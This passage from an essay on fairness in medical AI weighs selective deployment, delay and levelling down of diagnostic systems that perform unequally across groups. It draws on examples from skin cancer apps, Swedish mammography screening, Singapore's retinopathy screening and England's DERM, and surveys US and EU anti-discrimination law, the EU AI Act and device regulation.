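They rule out expedited deployment because it would mean accepting harm to dark-skinned patients in order to help others. But their answer depends on the kind of mistake the app makes. If it mostly gives dark-skinned users false alarms, and these lead more of them to see a specialist and get effective treatment, it may do them more good than harm. In that case everyone should get it, with accurate figures on its sensitivity and specificity for each group. If the app does dark-skinned users more harm than good overall, Google should offer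 it only to light-skinned patients while urgently gathering more data.

### Historic injustice

Dark-skinned patients, unlike men with breast cancer, have long suffered injustice in medicine. Vandersluis and Savulescu consider whether an app only for light-skinned patients would be like an emergency department that turned dark-skinned patients away. They think it would differ, because the hospital could admit everyone tomorrow by changing its policy, whereas nobody can build an accurate detector without the data to train it.

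They concede that the distinction is not clear-cut. The data may be missing because researchers made too little effort to reach these patients, or because of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. They also point out that Google, then worth $1.5 trillion, could presumably afford representative data, while the Cambridge team had a tiny budget. Their argument for selective deployment assumes that money alone could not have solved the problem quickly.

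Given that assumption, delay does nothing to correct the injustice, because it denies light-skinned patients a better test without giving dark-skinned patients one. Vandersluis and Savulescu would address the injustice directly by making it a priority to collect data from the excluded patients, with government money if necessary. Meanwhile, health services should make it easier and cheaper for these patients to see a doctor and train staff to recognise disease in a wider range of people. They could also use a more sensitive assessment for these patients, though this would cause more false alarms. Developers should explain openly why they have excluded a group and when they expect to include it.

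Somebody might still object that people who are already worse off should not have to wait longest. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that, by this reasoning, tens of thousands of women should have gone without the Cambridge model because men could not use it. Limiting the objection to victims of historic injustice does not help much, because the model also excluded men of African descent, who are more likely to get breast cancer than white men.

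Finally, a critic could say that dark-skinned patients deserve priority as a group. Vandersluis and Savulescu agree, but cite Parfit's view that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh this priority. They concede more than they need to, because priority affects a choice only when the worse-off group would do better under one of the options, and delay by itself does not benefit dark-skinned patients. Priority would matter if delay brought forward a version that works for them, or if selective deployment made their care worse.

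Selective deployment could also make care worse for the patients it excludes. Critics of DermAssist feared that its false alarms would flood doctors' offices. If light-skinned users filled the appointments, dark-skinned patients would wait longer for the human diagnosis meant to protect them. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend selective deployment only "so long as care for those patients remains unchanged", and a health service would have to monitor waiting times to know whether it had.

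### What waiting can cost

The best evidence of what patients lose when a health service waits comes from a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, radiologists read each mammogram twice. In the other group, an AI system decided which mammograms needed one reading and which needed two, and helped radiologists spot cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

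The published figures imply that radiologists with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. A service that screened 100,000 women and delayed adopting the system by one round would find about 140 fewer cancers in that round.

Not all of those women would be worse off. The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference, about 21 per 100,000, was not statistically significant. Without AI, most of the extra cancers found in the AI group would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have been slow-growing, and for others an early diagnosis may save a life. The trial's evidence that AI finds cancers earlier is stronger than its evidence that AI improves women's health.

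The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see on a mammogram, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. This gain of 11.1 points was larger than the 6.7 points for women overall, so the system narrowed the gap in sensitivity by helping the worse-served group most.

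The exception was in-situ cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that sensitivity for these cancers was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. A service could not exclude women with in-situ cancer, since nobody knows before screening who has it.

Hall also notes that the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity, and used one AI system and one make of mammography equipment at four Swedish sites. A country with a different population cannot tell from this trial whether every ethnic group would benefit. Waiting for proof would avoid that uncertainty but delay up to 140 diagnoses per 100,000 women in each screening round. A screening service could instead introduce the system and record results by ethnic group from the start. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram, which should limit the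 harm if the AI does badly for some women.

### The case for delay

The case for delay is stronger when a system is known to fail a group that medicine has neglected before. When an app refuses dark-skinned users, they learn once again that a new treatment is for other people. In *Generalization*, a paper on how selective deployment could work technically, Goetz, Seedat, Vandersluis and colleagues (2024) find it easier to justify excluding patients by biological sex than by social categories. Marginalised people are more likely to be missing from training data, so a rule that excludes whoever is missing can make past neglect a reason for further neglect.

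Vandersluis and Savulescu think that being open about why patients are excluded protects their dignity. Openness may help, but sometimes the honest explanation will be that the developer never collected the data, and hearing this gives patients no obvious reason to feel respected.

Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, replied to Goetz and colleagues and cited Vandersluis and Savulescu. They accept that an initial count of the benefits may favour selective deployment, but doubt the figures behind it. Developers test a system under the most favourable conditions it will ever have. If it already fails for some groups in testing, its benefits for the others may also be much smaller than they appear. In the screening example, if sensitivity in group 1 turned out to be 75% in practice, selective deployment would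 prevent 50 missed cancers, not 200.

The proposed remedy involves a short delay for everyone. Hospitals would first run a system without showing its predictions to doctors, and compare those predictions with what happens to patients. This delay has a definite purpose and end, and it can also produce data on patients the developer left out.

"Temporary" exclusion may last for years. Vandersluis and Savulescu call this a major practical problem with their own proposal, because a company that can sell a version for the majority has less reason to pay for one that works for everybody. Dermatology has a poor record of including people with darker skin. Mic's *Technology for detecting skin cancer is forging ahead* describes a review of 21 public datasets with more than 100,000 images. Of the 2,436 images with a recorded skin colour, only ten showed brown skin and only one dark brown or Black skin.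 Skin cancer is rarer in people with darker skin, which explains part of the gap, but Columbia Gorge News also blames clinical norms that doctors developed mainly around white patients.

If a repaired system would reach 90% sensitivity in both groups, 200 cancers would be missed in each round after the repair. In each round before it, 650 would be missed under delay and 450 under selective deployment. Delay therefore results in fewer missed cancers overall only if selective deployment would exclude group 2 for more than 1.8 times as long as the delay. For example, if the developer would repair a withheld system in five rounds, delay is better only if repairing one already on sale would take more than nine. For group 2 alone, delay is better if it brings the repair forward at all.

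Withholding a system has some of the same weaknesses as degrading it to put pressure on developers. A company with nothing to sell might hurry, but it might also abandon the product. Income from the first version could pay for the second, and excluded patients could benefit from lessons learned in the first release, as what Vandersluis and Savulescu call "fast followers". Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for releasing a system in stages, and that the company carries out its plan for the remaining groups on time. Enforcing this would give patients in group 1 the system now and still hold the company to a deadline, but the case for delay is much stronger if regulators don't enforce it.

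Developers can often close performance gaps between groups where suitable data exist. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) cites a study in which extra training on varied, carefully chosen images closed the gap between light and dark skin. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept, however, that some groups may always be too small for an algorithm to serve reliably, and may need to rely on human care permanently.

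### Patients who are hard to classify

Selective deployment works only if the service can tell who belongs to the excluded group. If it mistook a fifth of group 2 for members of group 1, it would use the system on 200 people with cancer in group 2 and find 55% of their cancers, when doctors alone would have found 65%. Group 2 would then have 20 more missed cancers than under delay, so selective deployment would no longer dominate.

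People of mixed ancestry do not fit neatly into racial categories, and the patients a model serves badly may not share any familiar category. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) lists groups that researchers found by searching a model's results. In men with a high body mass index, sensitivity was 10%, plus or minus 10 points, although specificity was 95%. A hospital that knew this could exclude those men. But six of the eleven groups have "unknown" in their description, and a hospital cannot exclude patients based on a trait that nobody has identified.

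An algorithm could do the sorting instead. One kind flags patients who differ from those in the training data, and another estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so that doctors can take over the doubtful cases. Goetz and colleagues warn that these tools can fail in the same way as the model itself, and would then miss the patients they are meant to protect. They recommend keeping a person involved whenever a result directly affects a patient in a medium- or high-risk setting. Vandersluis and Savulescu go further and say that if no workable method of exclusion exists, developers should delay the system until it works reasonably well for underrepresented groups.

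A developer could also give everyone access, along with information about the system's accuracy for patients like them. *One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that a biased model with clear warnings may still be useful, especially where doctors have no other support. But warnings, like exclusion, require the developer to know which patients the system fails and to have enough data to estimate how often.

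### Unequal benefits in Singapore

Many real systems harm no group but help some more than others. In *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, Muyskens, Ballantyne, Savulescu and colleagues (2024) discuss a system from Singapore that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness. It found 97.1% of the cases that needed a specialist among Malay patients, 99.3% among Indian patients and 100% among Chinese patients.

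Malay people were already at a disadvantage, making up at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those referred to specialists for the condition. Muyskens and colleagues do not know how much of this gap comes from discrimination rather than other causes, such as lower attendance at screening. If the people who grade the photographs were biased against Malay patients, replacing some of their work with the system would narrow the gap. Muyskens and colleagues doubt this, because the graders see anonymous images. They calculate that if attendance explains the whole gap, using the system would slightly lower the Malay share of referrals, to 7.1%.

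The system could increase the number of Malay patients referred even as their share of referrals fell. Of every 1,000 people referred now, 73 are Malay and 927 are not. If human graders find 90% of cases in every group, as Muyskens and colleagues assume, the system would raise these numbers to about 79 and 1,030. Withholding it to keep the Malay share at 7.3% would therefore deny specialist care to about six Malay patients and a hundred others.

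Muyskens and colleagues conclude that a hospital may use a system with some remaining bias if introducing it reduces the influence of bias, even if overall inequality grows. A hospital may also use one if the benefit is large enough and every group shares in it, even if unequally. They consider the objection that using such a system is disrespectful, but find it hard to apply when more Malay patients would get a diagnosis. Hospitals routinely use pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, even though they are often less accurate on darker skin.

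Muyskens and colleagues' case depends heavily on the 90% figure, their low-end estimate for human graders. Elsewhere they describe the system and the graders as about equally sensitive. If so, the main benefit is cheaper and faster screening, and Malay patients would gain from it only if the service used the savings to screen more people. They recommend introducing the system together with efforts to make screening more accessible and culturally acceptable to Malay patients.

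The second condition is also easy to meet. In the original screening example, penalised training finds 90 more cancers than doctors alone and improves detection in both groups. It might therefore pass, even though deploying the system as trained would find 300 more. The conditions can help a hospital decide whether a system is acceptable, but they don't show whether a better version was available.

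Singapore may have had one. The system's specificity was 82% for Malay patients, compared with 73% for Indian and 76% for Chinese patients. A threshold that is too high for Malay patients would explain both their higher specificity and their lower sensitivity. Lowering it for them might raise their sensitivity, and human graders could catch many of the extra false alarms because they review images after the system does. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026) cites the two conditions and urges Singapore to clarify when, if ever, professionals may use a biased system.

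### Skin cancer checks in England

England has adopted something between selective and expedited deployment for DERM, an AI system that assesses smartphone photographs of skin lesions in patients referred by a general practitioner. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, British dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% of these are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, but only 6% of the urgent ones turn out to be cancer. A system that could safely rule out cancer in the rest would free a great deal of doctors' time.

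NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments and technology, had little evidence about how well DERM works on darker skin, partly because skin cancer is rarer in people with darker skin. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* allows hospitals to use DERM while its maker gathers more evidence, but recommends that a healthcare professional review the cases of people with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives the period for gathering evidence as three years, and says that for other patients hospitals may use DERM either as an automated tool or with a professional's review.

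This meets several of the conditions that Vandersluis and Savulescu set. Patients with black or brown skin keep a human check, the exclusion from fully automated assessment is public, and the company must confirm that it has agreements to generate the evidence. NICE's draft research plan included accuracy on black or brown skin. The rule also depends on skin colour, which staff can see, although they will have to judge whose skin counts as brown.

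The human check may work less well for some patients. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, both dermatologists and primary care doctors were less accurate on dark skin when they worked without AI. Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss DermAssist, which apparently also sent doubtful images to a person. They think such an arrangement could serve underrepresented patients well and produce new data, but they warn against describing it as giving everyone the algorithm. If the queue for human review in England is longer than the queue for DERM, patients with black or brown skin will wait longer for an answer.

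NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. Since skin cancer is rare in people with darker skin, there may not be enough cases in three years to measure DERM's sensitivity for them. NICE would then have to decide whether to extend the human review, drop it without good evidence, or stop using the system for everyone.

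## What the law asks for

England's rule that a professional should review the cases of people with black or brown skin gives patients different care according to their skin colour. Whether that is equal treatment depends on which kind of equality is meant. Formal equality means treating people alike, whatever group they belong to, while substantive equality means improving the position of disadvantaged groups, which can require treating them differently.

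The two standards often conflict in the screening example. Penalised training meets the formal standard because it applies one model and one threshold to everybody, but it finds fewer cancers in both groups than the system as trained. A lower threshold for group 2 would find more of that group's cancers but would break the rule of like treatment. The cap fails both standards because the service discards scores only for group 1 patients and nobody in group 2 gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down produces formal equality at best and wastes a chance to reduce long-standing inequalities.

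No general American or European rule on medical AI requires equal sensitivity across groups. The law is less settled on whether a developer may level down, and the main American precedents do not involve medicine.

### Levelling down in American courts

In the early 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, had four public swimming pools for white residents and one for Black residents. After a federal court declared this kind of segregation unconstitutional, the city opened its parks, golf courses and zoo to everyone but closed the pools. Black residents sued to have them reopened. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the city, five to four. The majority held that a city has no constitutional duty to run swimming pools, and that closing them had affected both races alike. Justice White, dissenting, thought the closure expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to mix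 with white people.

*Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) concerned a law that cut the benefits some retired people received through their husband or wife. For five years, Congress exempted women from the cut, but exempted men only if they had depended on their wives financially. Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, sued for the same exemption. Under another clause, everyone would lose the exemption if a court struck it down, so Mathews could not gain money by winning. The Supreme Court let him sue anyway. It reasoned that unequal treatment is an injury in itself, and that a court can cure it by taking a benefit away from the favoured group or extending it to the other. He lost the case because the justices accepted the exemption as a way to protect people who had planned their retirement under the old rules.

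In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Court did level down. Luis Ramón Morales-Santana was born abroad to unmarried parents, and only his father was an American citizen. The father could pass on his citizenship only if he had lived in the United States for ten years, including five after the age of 14. He was 20 days short of the five. An unmarried mother needed just one year. The Court found the difference unconstitutional but did not extend the one-year rule to fathers. Justice Ginsburg wrote that courts usually extend a benefit in such cases, but here the longer requirement was the main rule and the one-year rule for mothers was an exception. The Court concluded that Congress would rather have dropped the exception, so unmarried mothers would have to meet the longer requirement in future, and Morales-Santana did not gain citizenship.

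American law therefore permits levelling down as a remedy, although courts lean towards extending benefits. Under the reasoning in *Palmer*, withholding the screening system from everyone, like closing the pools, would not deny either group equal protection. But all three cases concerned officials who had divided people by race or sex. A system that applies the same model to every patient and happens to work better for some does not divide them this way, so a patient in group 2 might have no constitutional claim.

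### Brake's objection

The legal scholar Deborah Brake (2004), in *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off*, criticised courts for accepting levelling down so readily. Brake argues that discrimination marks some people as less worthy of concern, as well as giving them unequal shares, and that taking a benefit away from everyone can deepen that injury. Black residents of Jackson lost the one pool they had and learned that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones. Relational egalitarians object to levelling down on similar grounds.

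If the message matters, the same act can be an insult in one place and a show of support in another. Benton County's suspension of marriage licences and Jackson's closure of its pools both took something away from everybody, but gay and lesbian residents saw the suspension as support. Group 2 would probably not see the cap that way.

When courts level down, the usual defence is that judges should not spend public money that a legislature never approved. This argument has some force in a dispute over pensions, particularly when Congress has specified what should happen if the law is struck down. It does not justify levelling down by a hospital or a developer, which can choose the better remedy itself.

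### The position in EU law

European courts have also accepted levelling down, but only for the future. In *Smith v Avdel Systems* (1994), a British company had let women draw a full pension at 60 and men at 65, a difference the European Court of Justice had already ruled unlawful. The company responded by raising the women's age to 65. The Court allowed this from the date of the change, but required the company to treat men as generously as women for the period between the earlier ruling and the change.

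The Court applied the same approach to a public holiday in *Cresco Investigation* (2019). Austrian law gave members of four churches a paid holiday on Good Friday, and the Court held that other workers could claim the same right until Austria changed the law. Austria then abolished the holiday for everyone. Workers may now choose a day for themselves, but it comes out of their existing leave.

The duty to level up in the meantime protects people effectively when the benefit is money or time off, because an employer can extend it immediately. But a court cannot order a hospital to give group 2 a test with 90% sensitivity if nobody has built one. The duty would matter more if the hospital had a system that worked for group 2 and refused to offer it to them.

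EU law also differs from the American constitutional rule in covering unintended harm. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. EU directives apply this test to race in healthcare and to sex in services. A hospital that deployed the screening system as trained could point to the 100 extra cancers found in group 2. But the hospital would find it harder to show that the wider gap was necessary if the developer could have reached 80% sensitivity for that group by shifting effort. The test does not rule out levelling down either, because making the model worse for everyone can also close the gap.

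### Section 1557 and decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued detailed rules in 2024, including one on "patient care decision support tools", which are any tools that support clinical decisions, automated or not. Under eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the online text of the regulations, a hospital that takes federal money has three duties:

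- It must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the second and third duties. The duties apply to whoever receives the money, including a university hospital that builds its own model, so they apply to a company that sells a model only if it also receives such funding. According to *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, the rule excludes tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as those for scheduling. It would therefore probably not cover the system that predicted missed appointments, although the general ban on discrimination still would.

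HHS did not define reasonable efforts in the rule, but the explanation published with it said the department would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. HHS did not prescribe how to reduce the risk, and it expected to examine race more closely than age because age more often has a sound clinical purpose. The *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* adds that HHS did not intend to hinder the use of such tools. A hospital can therefore keep a formula that includes race, provided it knows that race is included and takes reasonable steps, such as training staff or reviewing borderline results.

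The second and third duties depend on what goes into a tool, not on how well it works. Suppose the two groups in the screening example are racial groups and the system uses only scans.

| Choice | Where race comes in | Duty to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy as trained | Nowhere | No |
| Penalised training | Training only | Probably not |
| Shift effort to group 2 | Collecting data and training | Probably not |
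| Cap group 1 | Deciding whose scores to ignore | Yes |
| Lower threshold for group 2 | Deciding whom to flag | Yes |
| Separate models | Deciding which model to use | Yes |

So a hospital could adopt the penalised system, which misses 210 more cancers than the system as trained, without triggering either duty. But if it lowered the threshold for group 2 to find more cancers, it would have to justify and monitor the change.

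### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The rule on decision support tools was still in force in late 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the rule on decision support tools. HHS confirmed that all other provisions remain in force.

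A change to another civil rights law matters more for gaps in accuracy. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. HHS used to apply it to practices that had a discriminatory effect, even without a discriminatory purpose. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for effects alone, arguing that this liability had encouraged organisations to balance results by race. The department will still treat statistical gaps as possible evidence of intent. Paula Stannard, the director of its civil rights office, said that HHS would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

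The Section 1557 regulations require hospitals to obey the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, so deleting some of those prohibitions weakens Section 1557 for race too. A patient could still argue that the general ban in Section 1557 covers unintended harm, since the regulations state that the specific prohibitions do not limit that ban, but HHS seems unlikely to agree. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a summary by an association of care providers for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title VI, so it does not affect the separate regulations on sex, age and disability. Private individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI over effects alone since 2001.

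LeadingAge also reports that HHS deleted a clause that had let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. That clause was the most obvious legal support for a lower threshold for an underserved racial group. Without it, a hospital would have to persuade HHS or a court that such a threshold was not intentional discrimination, even if it was the best way to find more cancers. Separate models for racial groups and selective deployment that excludes patients by race carry the same risk. In September 2026, HHS (2026) found that admissions to Duke University's medical school had violated both Title VI and Section 1557, so the department is willing to use Section 1557 in cases about race.

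The cap is probably the least defensible choice under these rules. A hospital that discarded test scores because of a patient's race would be intentionally denying that patient a benefit. Penalised training is safer because everyone gets the same model, but a department hostile to racial balancing might still object. Shifting effort to group 2 is safer still, because the regulations continue to allow "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that have limited a group's participation, and collecting more scans from people the developer had neglected fits that description well.

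Thresholds that differ by sex are easier to defend. The regulations forbid treating people differently by sex in a way that causes more than minimal harm, but a hospital may decline a service it reasonably judges clinically inappropriate for a particular patient. Suppose an American clinic copied Stockholm's bowel cancer cut-offs. A man with a reading of 60 could complain that a woman with the same reading would get a colonoscopy. The clinic could answer that the test misses more cancers in women, so the same reading means different things in men and women. It could not give that answer if it had chosen the cut-offs only to make two percentages match.

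### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In the Act as first adopted, this category included most medical AI that needs certification by an outside body before sale. Under Article 10, developers must use data that represent the intended patients well enough, check the data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find. Other articles require an appropriate level of accuracy, and instructions that report performance for specific groups where appropriate.

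These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates require stand-alone high-risk systems to comply from 2 December 2027 and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The first date applies to software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which the Act lists separately, and the second to most other medical AI.

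The EU AI Act also makes it easier to look for bias. European data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity, so developers may be unable to check whether a model fails one ethnic group. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend this permission.

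A developer could not easily meet these requirements by degrading a model. Article 10 is mostly about data, and penalising the gap does not make a poor sample of group 2 more representative. But the Act does not ban levelling down. If the data were good and the penalised model still reached an appropriate level of accuracy, a developer could present narrowing the gap as a measure against bias. Much would depend on what accuracy regulators consider appropriate, and on whether they ask about the better model the developer set aside.

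The Act does not forbid separate thresholds or models, so their legality depends on discrimination law. An EU directive on sex equality in services states that differences in healthcare that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination, which would cover Stockholm's cut-offs. There is no equivalent statement for race. A threshold based on ethnicity could count as direct discrimination, which a hospital generally cannot justify by showing good results. The hospital would have to argue that the patients were not in comparable situations, or rely on the exception for measures that compensate for disadvantage. A threshold based on a measured trait, such as skin pigment, would be less open to legal challenge.

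### Device regulators

Most medical AI also has to satisfy device regulators, who mainly ask whether a product is safe and works for its intended patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of AI devices report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity and other factors such as disease severity. Such reporting would reveal levelling down as well as gaps between groups, but the guidance is not binding, and reporting gaps does not by itself close them.

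The FDA came closer to a parity constraint in draft guidance on pulse oximeters, also from January 2025. It proposed limiting both the overall error and the difference in error between people with lighter and darker skin. A maker could narrow the difference by making readings worse for lighter skin, but only until the overall error reached its limit. The limit on overall error works like a minimum rate constraint.

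The FDA allows most devices onto the American market because it finds them as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale. A developer could therefore win clearance for the penalised screening system if it beat the older product, even if the developer had a better version it wasn't using. European device law is somewhat stricter. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and regulators judge that balance against the current state of the art. If the regulator knew about the better version, a developer who gave up 210 cancer diagnoses to close a gap would struggle to explain how this improved the balance.

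Device regulators accept group-specific cut-offs supported by clinical evidence. The FDA has cleared blood tests for heart attacks with different limits for women and men, because healthy men tend to have more of the protein the tests measure. A maker can also seek approval only for patients in whom it has shown the device works, as with a cancer model intended for women. Approval lets the company sell the device, but an American hospital that used race to decide who gets it would still be accountable to HHS.
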